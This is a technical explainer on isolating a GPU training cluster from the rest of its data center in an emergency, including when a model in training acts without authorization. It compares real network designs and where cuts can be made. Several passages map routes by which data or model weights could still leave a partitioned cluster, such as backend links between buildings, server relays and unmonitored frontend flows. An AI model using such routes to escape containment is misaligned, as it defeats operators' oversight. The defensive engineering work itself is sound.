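# Partitioning a GPU training cluster from the rest of its data center

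## Which networks connect a training cluster to its data center?

An AI training cluster is a group of servers that work together to train large AI models, using chips called GPUs to do the arithmetic. Several networks connect these servers to one another, to the internet, and to the rest of the data center, which includes storage, login and scheduling machines, and often clusters doing unrelated work for other customers.

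An operator might have to cut off one cluster in an emergency, because of an intruder or because a model in training had begun to do things nobody authorized. Whether the rest of the building could keep running depends on what the cluster shares with the co-located workloads (every job or service in the building outside the cluster). Much of that sharing happens in the networks.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Pausing selected jobs is a milder step than cutting a whole cluster off at the network. OpenAI also added network controls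 designed so that one compromised workload or service cannot by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks.

### Servers, racks and pods

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, part of a reference design for cloud providers, describes servers built as flat trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. A rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine trays of switches. Racks are grouped into pods, which are standard blocks with their own switches. A pod holds up to 1,152 GPUs (16 racks), and one data center can have up to 64 pods, or almost 74,000 GPUs.

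All the GPU pods in the design depend on one more pod, the Core POD. It holds the high-speed storage, the control nodes that run the operator's services, some general-purpose servers, and the edge equipment with the firewalls that face the outside world. So two clusters on separate GPU racks may still share everything in the Core POD.

Switches, which pass packets of data from one cable to another, usually follow a leaf-and-spine pattern. Servers plug into leaf switches, and every leaf connects to a layer of spine switches above it, so traffic between servers on different leaves goes up to a spine and back down. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a smaller design for corporate customers, in which two independent leaf-and-spine networks, or "planes", connect the GPUs. Each GPU's 800 Gb/s link splits into two halves, one to a leaf switch in each plane. If one plane fails, the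 GPUs can still communicate through the other at half the bandwidth. This improves reliability but makes it harder to isolate a machine quickly, because closing its port on one plane leaves it connected through the other.

### One training step

Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The model processes a batch of text, and the software computes how wrong the model's predictions were and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model). *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the network traffic this produces.

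The training text comes from storage over the frontend network, the ordinary data center network that also carries logs, monitoring data and user connections. Engineers call this traffic "north-south" because it runs between the cluster and things outside it. Text adds little to the traffic, since a batch of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) is only 64 MB at four bytes per token.

The heavy traffic starts once the GPUs begin to compute. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers often spread the arithmetic of each layer over several. Those GPUs must combine partial results several times per layer, both as the model runs forward to make predictions and as the software works backward through the errors. Engineers keep this exchange, as far as possible, on NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs in the same server or rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture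 at CES 2026* lists NVLink at 1.8 TB/s per GPU in a GB300 rack, against 800 Gb/s for the network card that leads out of the rack. The NVLink figure counts both directions together, and there are eight bits in a byte, so NVLink carries about 900 GB/s in each direction against the network card's 100 GB/s, a ratio of nine to one.

In a typical large training run, several copies of the model process different text at the same time, and each copy computes its own gradients, which are numbers indicating how to change each parameter. The copies must combine their gradients before any of them updates, or they would become different models. They do this once per update with an operation called AllReduce, in which every participant contributes its numbers and receives the total. Between racks, AllReduce runs over the backend network, the high-bandwidth network that carries traffic between GPUs in different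 servers ("east-west" or "scale-out" traffic).

This needs its own network because of how much data it moves. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient value, produces 810 GB of gradients. If one copy of the model is spread over the 72 GPUs of a rack, each GPU holds $M = 11.25$ GB of them. In an AllReduce among $p$ participants, each one sends $2\frac{p-1}{p}M$ on average, which with 16 racks is about 21 GB per GPU per update. At full link speed, the backend card of a GB300 moves this in about 0.2 seconds. The frontend link, which four GPUs share, would need about 1.7 seconds, and the management port more than eleven minutes.

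No GPU can start the next step until the gradient exchange finishes, so a few slow GPUs delay the whole run. Avesani and colleagues measured how long the exchange takes on a deliberately small cluster, with one GPU per machine and 10 Gb/s links. It took 15% of each step with two GPUs and about 24% with seven, and seven GPUs did only 4.7 times the work of one. Those percentages don't apply to modern clusters, whose links are many times faster, but the exchange still tends to take a larger share of each step as GPUs are added, which is why operators spend so much on the backend network.

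Ordinary networking would waste much of that money, because the operating system at each end handles every message and may copy the data several times. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) bypasses the operating system by letting a network card read or write another machine's memory directly, including the memory on its GPUs. A software firewall in the server's operating system therefore cannot inspect RDMA traffic, so anyone who wants to block it must do so in the card or the switch.

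Two technologies carry most RDMA traffic in training clusters. InfiniBand is a complete network with its own cards and switches, and a central program called the subnet manager sets its routes and groups its ports. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) puts RDMA messages into ordinary Ethernet packets. The first version of RoCE worked only within one local Ethernet segment, but version 2 adds IP addresses so that routers can forward messages between segments. *AI Server Clusters* (Black, 2026), an overview by a Dell engineer, reports that backend networks are now usually Ethernet and occasionally InfiniBand.

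Every so often the run also saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after a failure. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, cites Meta's training of Llama 3, where a cluster of 16,000 accelerators had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Checkpoints are far bigger than the text that comes in, and they leave in bursts. One storage benchmark uses checkpoint sizes of 105 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 18 TB for a trillion (OpenSFS, 2026). ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that storage on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, saved a full 405-billion-parameter checkpoint in under ten seconds, at nearly 1 TB/s.

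Checkpoints usually travel over the frontend, either on the general network or on a separate storage network beside it. This is starting to change. Black describes a next step in which operators attach storage to the backend, beginning with the most demanding loads, including checkpoints. On such a cluster, cutting the frontend would leave a path to storage open through the backend.

### NVIDIA's four networks

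NVIDIA lists four networks in its design for cloud providers. The "tenant" in the first network's name is a customer who rents part of the data center. The table gives the bandwidth for a GB300 rack.

| Network | NVIDIA's name | Technology | Bandwidth | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Tenant Access Network | Ethernet | 400 Gb/s per four-GPU tray | Traffic between all parts of the data center, above all to and from storage |
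| Backend | Cluster Interconnect Network | Ethernet or InfiniBand | 800 Gb/s per GPU | GPU-to-GPU traffic between racks |
| Management | Secure Management Network | Ethernet | 1 Gb/s per tray | Configuration and control of the equipment |
| NVLink | NVLink | NVIDIA's own | 1.8 TB/s per GPU | GPU-to-GPU traffic within a rack |

The gap between backend and frontend bandwidth has been growing. A tray of the earlier GB200 had half the backend bandwidth and twice the frontend bandwidth of its successor, so the ratio of backend to frontend bandwidth rose from 2:1 to 8:1 in one generation. The newer Vera Rubin racks, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, still use NVLink inside the rack and InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks.

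For isolation, a network's reach matters more than its speed. Each rack has its own NVLink network, which cannot carry traffic to other racks. The frontend reaches the whole data center. The backend's reach is harder to define. NVIDIA describes it as the network that connects all the GPU racks, and Black says it can span anything from a few rows of racks to a full data center. If two clusters share a backend, separating them only on the frontend leaves them connected through the backend.

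### NIST's four zones

The US standards institute NIST divides the same building by function instead of by cable. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft with the number SP 800-239, describe four zones:

- The computing zone contains the GPU servers, along with NVLink and the backend network.
- The data storage zone holds datasets and other stored data on several tiers of storage.
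- The access zone faces outward. It checks the identity of users and administrators, takes in requests for AI services and moves datasets in and out, in some high-security sites through rate-limited gateways.
- The management zone runs the services that keep everything else in order, such as job schedulers, identity management, monitoring and DNS (the service that turns machine names into addresses).

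The frontend network is the main connection between the computing zone and the other three zones. A cut along the edge of the computing zone would therefore disconnect it from storage and users, but the GPUs could still exchange gradients.

Disconnecting the frontend network would probably also cut the servers off from the scheduler. This is easy to miss because the management zone and the management network are different things. NVIDIA's corporate design runs "in-band" management, meaning management over the working network, on the same frontend as storage and internet access. Schedulers and similar services normally reach the servers by that route.

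The management network proper is slow, but operators can still use it to reach machines that have been partitioned off. Every server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the motherboard. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, the BMC works independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators monitor the machine, switch its power off and on, and update its firmware. The same network usually reaches the management ports of switches and of DPUs (data processing units, network cards with their own processor, controlled by the operator rather than the server's user). Engineers call this an out-of-band path, which NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) defines as an alternate route that keeps management traffic apart from operational traffic. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for cloud providers,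 allows either a physically separate network or a virtual division of shared equipment, provided that administrators enter only through a hardened gateway machine. The virtual version is cheaper but worse in an emergency, since shutting down a shared switch would also cut the management path. NSA also warns that if both networks use the same login server, an intruder who takes it over can cross from the operational network into the management network.

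### What a fence is

A fence is a set of switch, network-card or firewall settings that blocks traffic between one cluster and everything else. The machines inside keep running, and operators may deliberately leave the management network open.

"Fencing" has an older and wider meaning. Red Hat's *Fencing*, from the manual for software that keeps services running across groups of servers, uses the word for any way of making a server unable to run its services, even when it has stopped responding to commands. The most common way is to cut the power. The manual also covers "fabric fencing", which cuts the server's access to the network or to a shared disk. This is closer to partitioning a training cluster, though it deals with single servers rather than thousands at once. Two of the manual's rules apply unchanged to a training cluster. A fencing device must not depend on the cluster's own network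 or on the target working properly. Logging in to a machine and telling it to shut down might be enough for a test, but Red Hat rules it out for production.

Stopping the job breaks the rule about the target because software on the servers has to receive the scheduler's cancellation order and carry it out. An intruder who controls those servers may be able to prevent that. Even if the run stops, every network connection remains in place.

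Cutting the power needs no such cooperation, but it erases the contents of memory. A training run loses all progress since the last checkpoint, and an investigation may lose evidence. For that reason, *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for victims from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises taking the network offline at the switch if several systems appear affected, and powering machines down only if they cannot be disconnected.

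To reverse fabric fencing, according to Red Hat, an administrator finds and fixes the problem and then restarts the server. Some devices then need an explicit "unfencing" command before they restore access.

How well a partition works depends on how the operator built the data center. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance for power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure, distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Two systems are physically separated if they share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system and keep it operating alone. Full physical isolation requires physical separation, so an operator who hasn't already built that separation can't add it when the system needs to be isolated.

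The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is meant to protect the systems being isolated, such as a power company's control systems, whereas isolating a suspect cluster protects everything outside it. The guidance is still useful for its list of shared dependencies, which includes data center switches, storage, login and name services, and time servers. After isolation, the cluster loses access to any of these services that run outside it, and the rest of the data center loses access to any that run inside.

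## How separate is the backend network in real designs?

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a dedicated backend. It describes RoCE clusters of thousands of GPUs, including one of 24,000 on which Meta trained a large version of Llama 3. Newer clusters are several times bigger, but most still have a separate backend.

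### Meta's two networks

Each server in Meta's design has three trays. One holds two CPUs and the frontend network cards. Another holds eight 400 Gb/s RDMA cards, flash storage and the switches that connect the server's internal components. The third holds eight GPUs, each paired with one of the RDMA cards. Training data, checkpoints and logs go through the frontend cards, while traffic between GPUs in different servers goes through the RDMA cards.

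From the rack upward, each network has its own switches. The frontend's switches lead to Meta's storage. The backend has three layers of its own:

- Rack training switches are the leaf layer and connect the GPUs in a rack.
- Cluster training switches are the spine layer and connect the racks of one "AI Zone".
- Aggregator training switches connect the AI Zones in a building.

Any two GPUs in a zone can communicate at full speed, but the links between zones have less capacity than the GPUs could use. This is called oversubscription, and it is a common way to save money. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Meta, gives the ratio for the Llama 3 network as 1:7. If every GPU in a zone sent data to another zone at the same moment, each would get about a seventh of its normal bandwidth. Meta's scheduler therefore divides large jobs between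 zones in the way that sends the least traffic between them.

Gangidi and colleagues give several reasons why Meta built two networks, but containment is not among them. The main reason was that Meta expected the networks to evolve independently. The two kinds of traffic also had different and often conflicting requirements, so engineers could try new routing and transport methods faster on a network that carried only training traffic. Physical separation also gave RoCE, which is sensitive to delay, the best possible conditions.

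Meta's two networks have separate switches but share every GPU server, so data can pass from one network to the other through any of those servers. They therefore fall short of physical separation as the Australian Signals Directorate defines it. Keeping storage traffic off the links that carry gradients is enough for performance, but containment requires that no data can pass between the networks.

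A program with full control of a server could relay data between the frontend and backend networks. A cluster of 24,000 GPUs has 3,000 such servers. If an operator closed the frontend ports on half of them, the other half could still relay traffic for the whole cluster.

Meta's newer frontend and backend networks also use the same switch models, which run the same in-house operating system, FBOSS (Meta, 2025). Engineers can use one set of tools on both networks, but a flaw in FBOSS could expose both at once.

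Smaller operators have copied the split for much the same reasons. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster built entirely from AMD's chips and network cards, with two physically separate networks. One carries only training traffic. The other connects each server, through a DPU, to a separate set of leaf and spine switches, and provides about 200 Gb/s to storage. The split was meant to keep storage operations from slowing the exchange of gradients. The second network also carries cluster management traffic, so an operator who disconnected it would lose the ability to manage the cluster.

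### Storage moves in with the frontend

The backend network has mostly had its own switches. Storage placement has varied more, and it determines what an operator loses by disconnecting the frontend.

NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD is a complete cluster that a customer owns and runs, in its own data center or a commercial one. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a version with B300 servers, in which high-speed storage has its own InfiniBand network, separate from the backend, though customers can choose Ethernet for storage instead. In-band management and internet access run on Ethernet. With storage on InfiniBand, an operator could in principle switch off the network that leads to the internet and leave the fast storage connected.

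The version with GB200 racks instead has five networks on four physical sets of equipment, because storage and in-band management share the same Ethernet switches (NVIDIA, 2025). Each tray of four GPUs has four 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards for the backend and two DPUs with a total of four 200 Gb/s Ethernet ports. Two of those ports are for storage, which leaves two for in-band management. NVIDIA says it merged these two networks to save money while keeping the storage performance that a large training cluster needs.

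The separation on the shared switches comes from VXLAN, a technique in which switches wrap each packet in an outer packet marked with the number of a virtual network. Several networks can then use the same equipment without mixing their traffic. The in-band network also carries a good deal more than management commands:

- users' connections to the job scheduler
- slower storage for home directories and log files
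- access to outside code repositories and data sources

The out-of-band management network shares an Ethernet spine with storage and internet traffic. Its 1 Gb/s switches connect up to that spine, where it runs as another VXLAN, although NVIDIA counts it as a separate physical network and says the devices on it should be physically isolated from users. A standard unit of eight racks, or 576 GPUs, has two of these spine switches. An operator who shut both down to cut off storage and the internet would probably also lose management access, including to the InfiniBand and NVLink switches.

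Where the SuperPOD connects to the customer's own network, the design advertises routes to the in-band network, the out-of-band network and the building management system, which controls cooling and power. (Advertising a route means telling neighboring routers that they can reach a network by that path.) So unless the customer adds a firewall, a machine on the corporate network may have a path to the management ports. But cutting the whole connection in an emergency could separate the racks from the system that manages their cooling.

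Outside NVIDIA, the trend also seems to be toward merging the frontend and storage networks. Techstrong TV's *Introduction to Cisco AI Cluster Networking Design with Paresh Gupta* records a November 2025 talk in which Gupta, a Cisco engineer, drops earlier advice to build the two separately. In the year or two since that advice, most of the customers Gupta works with have merged them, mainly to cut costs. Operators had also found that frontend traffic was light enough to fit easily on a 400 Gb/s network built for storage. The GPU backend stayed separate, and some storage products also need their own backend network. Gupta's account is an impression from working with customers rather than a survey, but NVIDIA's GB200 design also merges the frontend and storage networks, for the same reason.

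Because the merged network carries internet and storage traffic over the same links, an operator can no longer block the internet and keep storage by disconnecting one set of cables. Only switch or network card settings can separate the two.

Those settings must also handle RDMA. The GB200 SuperPOD's fast storage uses RoCE, so a firewall in the server's operating system would miss storage traffic on the frontend, just as it misses backend traffic.

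### Google and AWS draw the line elsewhere

Google trains its models on TPUs, AI chips it designs itself. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three networks. A fast interconnect links the chips within a pod, as NVLink does within a rack. Virgo, the backend, carries RDMA traffic between pods and can link 134,000 chips. Jupiter, Google's established data center network, is the frontend and connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers.

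So far this resembles Meta's split, and Google gives the same first reason for it, that the two networks can evolve independently. But when a training run outgrows one site, Google carries the training traffic between sites over Jupiter, its frontend network. Google's division between the networks therefore depends partly on how far the traffic has to go, whereas Meta's depended on what the traffic was for.

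Closing the frontend at one Google site would therefore interrupt storage and user access, and would also disconnect that site's part of any multi-site training run from the rest. Multi-site runs also make monitoring harder. A long, heavy outward flow should stand out on a frontend that normally carries only text, logs and the occasional checkpoint. If the same network also carries gradients to other sites, heavy outward flows are normal, and someone could more easily copy out a model's parameters unnoticed.

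Virgo can also expand across several data centers, according to *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026).

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, separates the two kinds of traffic by rule, inside the network card. Customers attach its RDMA device, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), to the servers they rent. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that a single network interface can provide two devices, one that handles ordinary internet-style (IP) traffic and one that bypasses the operating system and carries the fast traffic between servers. A customer can also order an EFA-only interface, which has no IP address. Even then, the two kinds of traffic may share a card, because AWS's *Maximize network bandwidth on Amazon EC2 instances with multiple network cards* recommends putting both an ordinary interface and an EFA-only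 interface on a server's first card, if that card supports EFA.

AWS's rules provide some containment. Routers cannot forward EFA traffic, and it cannot leave the customer's virtual private cloud (a private network that exists in software on shared equipment) or its Availability Zone (a group of one or more data centers in one area). Meta's 2024 paper describes no comparable limit on backend traffic. But AWS's limits do not apply to ordinary IP traffic from the same interface, which remains routable, so an intruder could use it to send data out of the cluster.

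Another difference is which servers can use the fast network. AWS designed EFA to run on its existing network and offers it on general-purpose and storage servers as well as on machines with AI chips, so a customer cannot assume that everything with an EFA connection is part of a training cluster. In AWS's largest installations, the physical layout may be closer to a conventional backend than the manual suggests. Amazon describes Project Rainier as a cluster built from tens of thousands of 64-chip "UltraServers", in which EFA has its own yellow cables and connects the UltraServers both inside and across data centers.

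### Backends that span buildings

Training clusters quickly outgrew single buildings. Meta says its RoCE clusters grew from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. Few buildings have the power or space for the largest.

Meta first joined neighboring buildings. Si and colleagues report that engineers connected the aggregator switches of each building directly to those of every other, making one RoCE network that can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs and to which Meta can add buildings over time. The engineers also increased the bandwidth between zones, reducing the oversubscription from 1:7 to 1:2.8, and used the same ratio between buildings. Latency is still 7 times higher between racks in a zone than between GPUs in the same rack, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. The software that organizes the gradient exchange has to allow for these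 differences, but it can use the same RDMA operations throughout.

In February 2026, Meta announced a larger version called backend aggregation (BAG), an extra layer of Ethernet switches above the spines that joins backends across buildings and regions. Meta gives its capacity between a pair of regions as 16 to 48 petabits (16 to 48 million gigabits) per second, which equals the full backend bandwidth of 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs with 800 Gb/s cards. Meta is using BAG in Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings.

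A building's connection to BAG depends on its network type. In a Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric, the switches coordinate before sending so that packets do not pile up at the receiving end. Meta has used this type to connect up to 18,432 AI chips, enough to fill a building. Each such building connects to BAG through a group of equipment called a backend edge pod. The other type, the Non-Scheduled Fabric, uses simpler switches with small buffers and steers packets around congestion. Its spine switches connect directly to BAG, without an edge pod. This difference matters for partitioning because backend traffic leaves the first type of building through one identifiable pod and the second through the whole spine layer.

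GPUs have less bandwidth between buildings than inside them. Meta gives a typical oversubscription of about 4.5:1 between a building's network and BAG, so each GPU gets a little over a fifth of its normal bandwidth if all of them send at once. That is still far more than most frontends provide. The only security measure Meta mentions is MACsec, which encrypts traffic on the links between BAG sites. This protects against someone tapping the fiber but doesn't restrict which servers may communicate over it.

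BAG also connects to Meta's backbone, the company's own long-distance network. In the 2024 design, data from a GPU could reach the rest of the company only by crossing to the frontend inside a server. Now the backend also has a physical connection.

Microsoft has taken a similar approach with its Fairwater data centers. *Infinite scale*, its November 2025 announcement of the Atlanta site, describes each Fairwater data center as a single cluster on one flat network, which can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. "Flat" here means that the Ethernet backend has only two layers of switches. The backend provides 800 Gb/s for each GPU. The building has two stories so that the racks can be closer together and the cables shorter.

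A long-distance optical network, the AI WAN (wide-area network), connects Atlanta to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says the two sites are about 700 miles apart. Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year as part of the effort. It calls the AI WAN "dedicated", but Data Center Frontier describes it as a distinct class of service within Microsoft's global network, so it may share some equipment with the rest of that network. An operator planning a partition would need to find out how much.

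### Exits from the backend

These designs differ in how training traffic can leave for another site.

| Design | How far the backend reaches | How training traffic gets to other sites |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 SuperPOD | The GPU racks of one installation | No link in the design |
| Meta, 2024 | One building | No link in the design |
| Meta, 2026 | Several buildings and regions | Backend aggregation layer |
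| Microsoft Fairwater | One site | AI WAN |
| Google Virgo | One or more data centers | Jupiter, the frontend network |
| AWS EFA | One customer's virtual network in one Availability Zone | Ordinary IP traffic only |

Suppose an operator closes every frontend connection in a Meta building that has a link to BAG. A program inside could still send data over the backend to a server in a second building, and that server could forward it through its own frontend. Checking the first building's frontend would not reveal this path.

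Using the hole requires a program on the receiving server, because an RDMA card writes only into memory that such a program has opened for the purpose. Each packet must also carry the right key. This is a real obstacle for an intruder who controls machines in only one building. It is a much smaller obstacle if the concern is the training run itself, because a run that spans both buildings already has software running in both, with connections open between them.

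The capacity of these exits also weakens a common defense, which is to limit the speed of a site's gateway. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s links between a SuperPOD and the customer's network. Copying out the 18 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model over two such links would take twelve minutes. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites deliberately make their gateways slower, which could stretch the copying to days or weeks and give staff time to notice. But the smallest capacity that Meta gives for a pair of regions is 80,000 times that of the two SuperPOD links, so data sent between regions would not be slowed by the first site's gateway. The data would still have to pass through a gateway at the second site to reach the internet, so rate limits work only if every site on a shared backend has them.

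Closing only some of the exits may achieve little, because engineers design backends to keep working when links fail. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes the networks of the largest training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft. MRC is an extension of RoCE that spreads each connection's packets over many paths, typically more than a hundred. If a packet is lost, the network card treats its path as failed and stops using it within a few tens of microseconds. The card keeps testing the path and uses it again if it recovers.

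Network cards work around failures well enough that staff can mostly ignore broken links between switches. In one training job on 75,000 GPUs, a spine switch stopped forwarding packets. The job slowed briefly and then recovered, and the switch's reboot some minutes later had no effect on it. If an operator closes one exit, the network card works around it in the same way as any other failure.

In these clusters the cards also choose the route. Each packet carries a list of the switches to pass through, and Araujo and colleagues turned off dynamic routing, which switches normally use to exchange information about the destinations they can reach. On a conventional network, an operator could isolate a cluster by withdrawing its routes and letting the change spread. Here the forwarding tables stay as installed, so someone would have to edit them directly or block the traffic another way. With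 a slight extension, the same addressing scheme also forwards packets between clusters.

This does not apply to every backend. In the GB200 SuperPOD, the InfiniBand network connects only the GPU racks, and all the outside links are on the Ethernet side. The servers and the management network are still the only ways out of the InfiniBand network, and closing the outside Ethernet links mostly isolates the cluster.

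### Buildings that hold one cluster

When a single cluster fills a building, little else there needs protecting from it. A Fairwater data center runs one cluster, and one of Meta's 18,432-chip networks can occupy an entire building. Apart from the power supply, which a sudden stop of the cluster could affect, the systems most at risk from a compromised cluster in such a building may be hundreds of miles away, at the other end of a backend link.

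But one cluster can run many jobs. Microsoft designed Fairwater for a mix of pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and moves work between sites to keep the GPUs busy. TechInformed reports that the network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Isolating the whole site would leave all of their jobs inside the same boundary as the suspect run.

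Meta's clusters already ran a mix of training jobs in 2023. Gangidi and colleagues randomly sampled about 30,000 of them from the last quarter of that year. Few used more than 128 GPUs, and most of the rest ran on a multiple of eight GPUs, meaning whole servers. Many of the jobs trained ranking and recommendation models. Even the large Llama 3 run used only 16,000 of its cluster's 24,000 GPUs, which left room for other work on 1,000 servers on the same backend.

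To cut off one run without stopping the other jobs, an operator has to set the boundary inside the backend, around that run's servers. Meta's older design offered at least one convenient boundary, the edge of an AI Zone, although a job too big for one zone would cross it. Flat networks have fewer such boundaries. Araujo and colleagues explain how to connect 131,072 GPUs with only two layers of switches, by splitting each GPU's 800 Gb/s network card into eight 100 Gb/s links and building eight parallel networks. Every spine switch in each network connects to all 512 of its leaf switches, so any spine may be carrying traffic for every job in the cluster, and shutting one down would isolate none of them. A leaf switch serves 256 network cards, which may well belong to more than one job.

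The case for cutting off a whole cluster is clearest for a smaller one, such as a SuperPOD in a company's own data center, next to the machines that run the rest of the business. Its backend network does not extend beyond the GPU racks. It also has a single owner, since NVIDIA supports several teams on one SuperPOD but not several separate customers. However, those teams may be running different jobs when the cluster is cut off, and they would all lose their outside connections at the same time.

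## Where could the cut be made, and what would each cut stop?

An operator can cut a cluster off at five places. From the outside in, they are the firewall at the data center's edge, the pod's frontend uplinks (the links from its frontend switches to the rest of the building), the frontend card or switch port of each server, the path to storage, and the backend uplinks to other pods or buildings. Each cut leaves other paths open, so fully isolating the cluster usually takes several.

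### A pod of 1,152 GPUs

NVIDIA's figures for cloud providers make it possible to count the equipment. A full pod of GB300 racks has 288 compute trays, each with one 400 Gb/s frontend card (a DPU) and four 800 Gb/s backend cards. The totals for the pod are:

- Frontend: $288 \times 400\ \text{Gb/s} = 115.2\ \text{Tb/s}$
- Backend: $1{,}152 \times 800\ \text{Gb/s} = 921.6\ \text{Tb/s}$

In Cisco's reference design for the same racks (2026), sixteen racks need eight frontend leaf switches and 64 backend leaf switches. The frontend leaves work in pairs, with each pair serving four racks. Every frontend card has two ports, one to each leaf in the pair, so the pod uses 576 switch ports. The network above the leaves depends on the size of the whole data center and affects how easily an operator can separate one pod from the others.

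### The edge firewall

NVIDIA's design puts the edge firewalls in the shared Core POD, and Cisco's connects the frontend to the outside through two or more border switches. A cut here would involve the least equipment, but shutting that equipment down would take every customer in the building offline. An operator would more likely add a rule that blocks only the suspect cluster's addresses.

That rule stops direct traffic between the cluster and the internet. The cluster can still reach storage, the scheduler and the other pods, because none of that traffic passes through the edge. In Cisco's largest layouts, a 16-rack pod can send 25.6 Tb/s into the rest of the frontend, 128 times the capacity of a SuperPOD's two recommended links to its owner's network. The 18 TB checkpoint would take twelve minutes over those links, but it could move elsewhere in the building in about six seconds if the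 receiving machines could accept it that fast. An intruder could then send it out slowly from a server whose address the firewall still allows.

Akamai's *East-West Is the New North-South* warns that most perimeter firewalls cannot see traffic between servers. Akamai sells security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim follows from where the firewall sits.

The edge rule would change almost nothing for some training runs. OpenAI's frontier training already runs without live internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An operator should check that the edge firewall works before relying on it. In a Cisco (2026) case study of an installation with two clusters, engineers had mounted the firewall in its rack but not yet configured it. Virtual networks separated the two clusters, which shared one physical network.

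### The pod's frontend uplinks

Closing the frontend uplinks stops all frontend traffic between the pod and the rest of the building and cuts the pod's route to the internet. The pod loses the scheduler, and it loses storage if storage is on the frontend. It also loses what NVIDIA's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* calls shared services, such as the login system and the software package registry, which run as a virtual network on the frontend. Traffic within the pod and all backend traffic continue.

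In data centers with more than 128 racks, Cisco gives each pod of 16 racks its own four frontend spine switches. Each switch has 16 uplinks, so an operator can separate the pod by closing 64 ports. All frontend traffic inside the pod keeps working.

Smaller data centers have no such boundary, because one layer of spine switches connects the GPU servers, storage, management servers and border switches. Shutting down that layer would disconnect all of them from one another. The operator would instead have to shut down 128 uplinks on the pod's eight leaf switches. That would also cut off each pair of leaves from the other pairs, splitting the pod's frontend into four isolated groups of 288 GPUs each.

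The islands could still exchange gradients over the backend, at least at first. But according to Juniper's *AI Use Case and Reference Design*, GPUs use the frontend to set up their backend connections, by exchanging the addresses and memory keys that RDMA requires. A job that had to open new connections between islands would probably fail, even though the backend was intact.

In Cisco's design, the management network keeps working after this cut because it has its own leaf and spine switches. This matters for safety as well as control, because the network also carries leak alarms from the liquid-cooled racks to the building management system, so that the coolant valves and the power can be shut off in time.

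In a cluster that a company owns, an operator may be able to make a more selective cut. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes an eight-rack version with 144 links to the company's network and 72 to storage. An operator could shut down only the links to the company's network, and the cluster would still have its storage. The two-rack version saves money by merging the backend and frontend into one set of equipment, divided only by virtual networks, so shutting down a switch could stop GPU traffic too.

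### Each server's card or switch port

A cut at the pod's uplinks suits a cluster that fills the pod. If the cluster uses only some of the pod's servers, or shares the pod with other customers, the operator has to cut off each server separately. For a whole pod, that means changing 288 cards or 576 switch ports.

This cut stops all of a server's frontend traffic, including traffic to other servers in its pod. The backend, NVLink and the management network still work. The cut usually affects no other customers, because NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends giving each server to a single customer where possible.

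The card allows finer control than the switch port. The operator could, for example, allow traffic to one storage system and block everything else. Because the card is a DPU, software on the server cannot easily change the rules the operator sets there. NVIDIA describes this as a hardware-rooted security boundary between the customer and the infrastructure.

Closing the switch port is cruder than setting a rule on the DPU, but safer, because the switch is outside the server. An intruder who had broken into the DPU could remove the rule, but could not reopen the port without also breaking into the switch. Red Hat's rule that a fencing device must not depend on its target is another reason to prefer the switch. An operator with enough time could use both, starting with the switch.

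Cutting a server off completely takes more work, because each of its four backend cards has a link to each of two parallel backend networks. With the two frontend links, that makes ten links per server and 2,880 for the pod, not counting management links.

### The path to storage

If storage shares the frontend network, a cut at either the uplinks or the servers normally cuts off access to storage too. An operator may want to handle storage separately, either to keep a training run supplied with data or to protect the stored data from the run.

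The storage equipment is a poor place to cut. In Cisco's 16-rack layout, all the customers share four storage leaf switches and up to 32 storage servers, so shutting down those switches would take storage away from everyone. But Cisco gives each customer a separate storage account and virtual network for storage traffic. Suspending the account or removing the virtual network would affect only that customer, although if the customer runs several clusters, they may all lose storage together.

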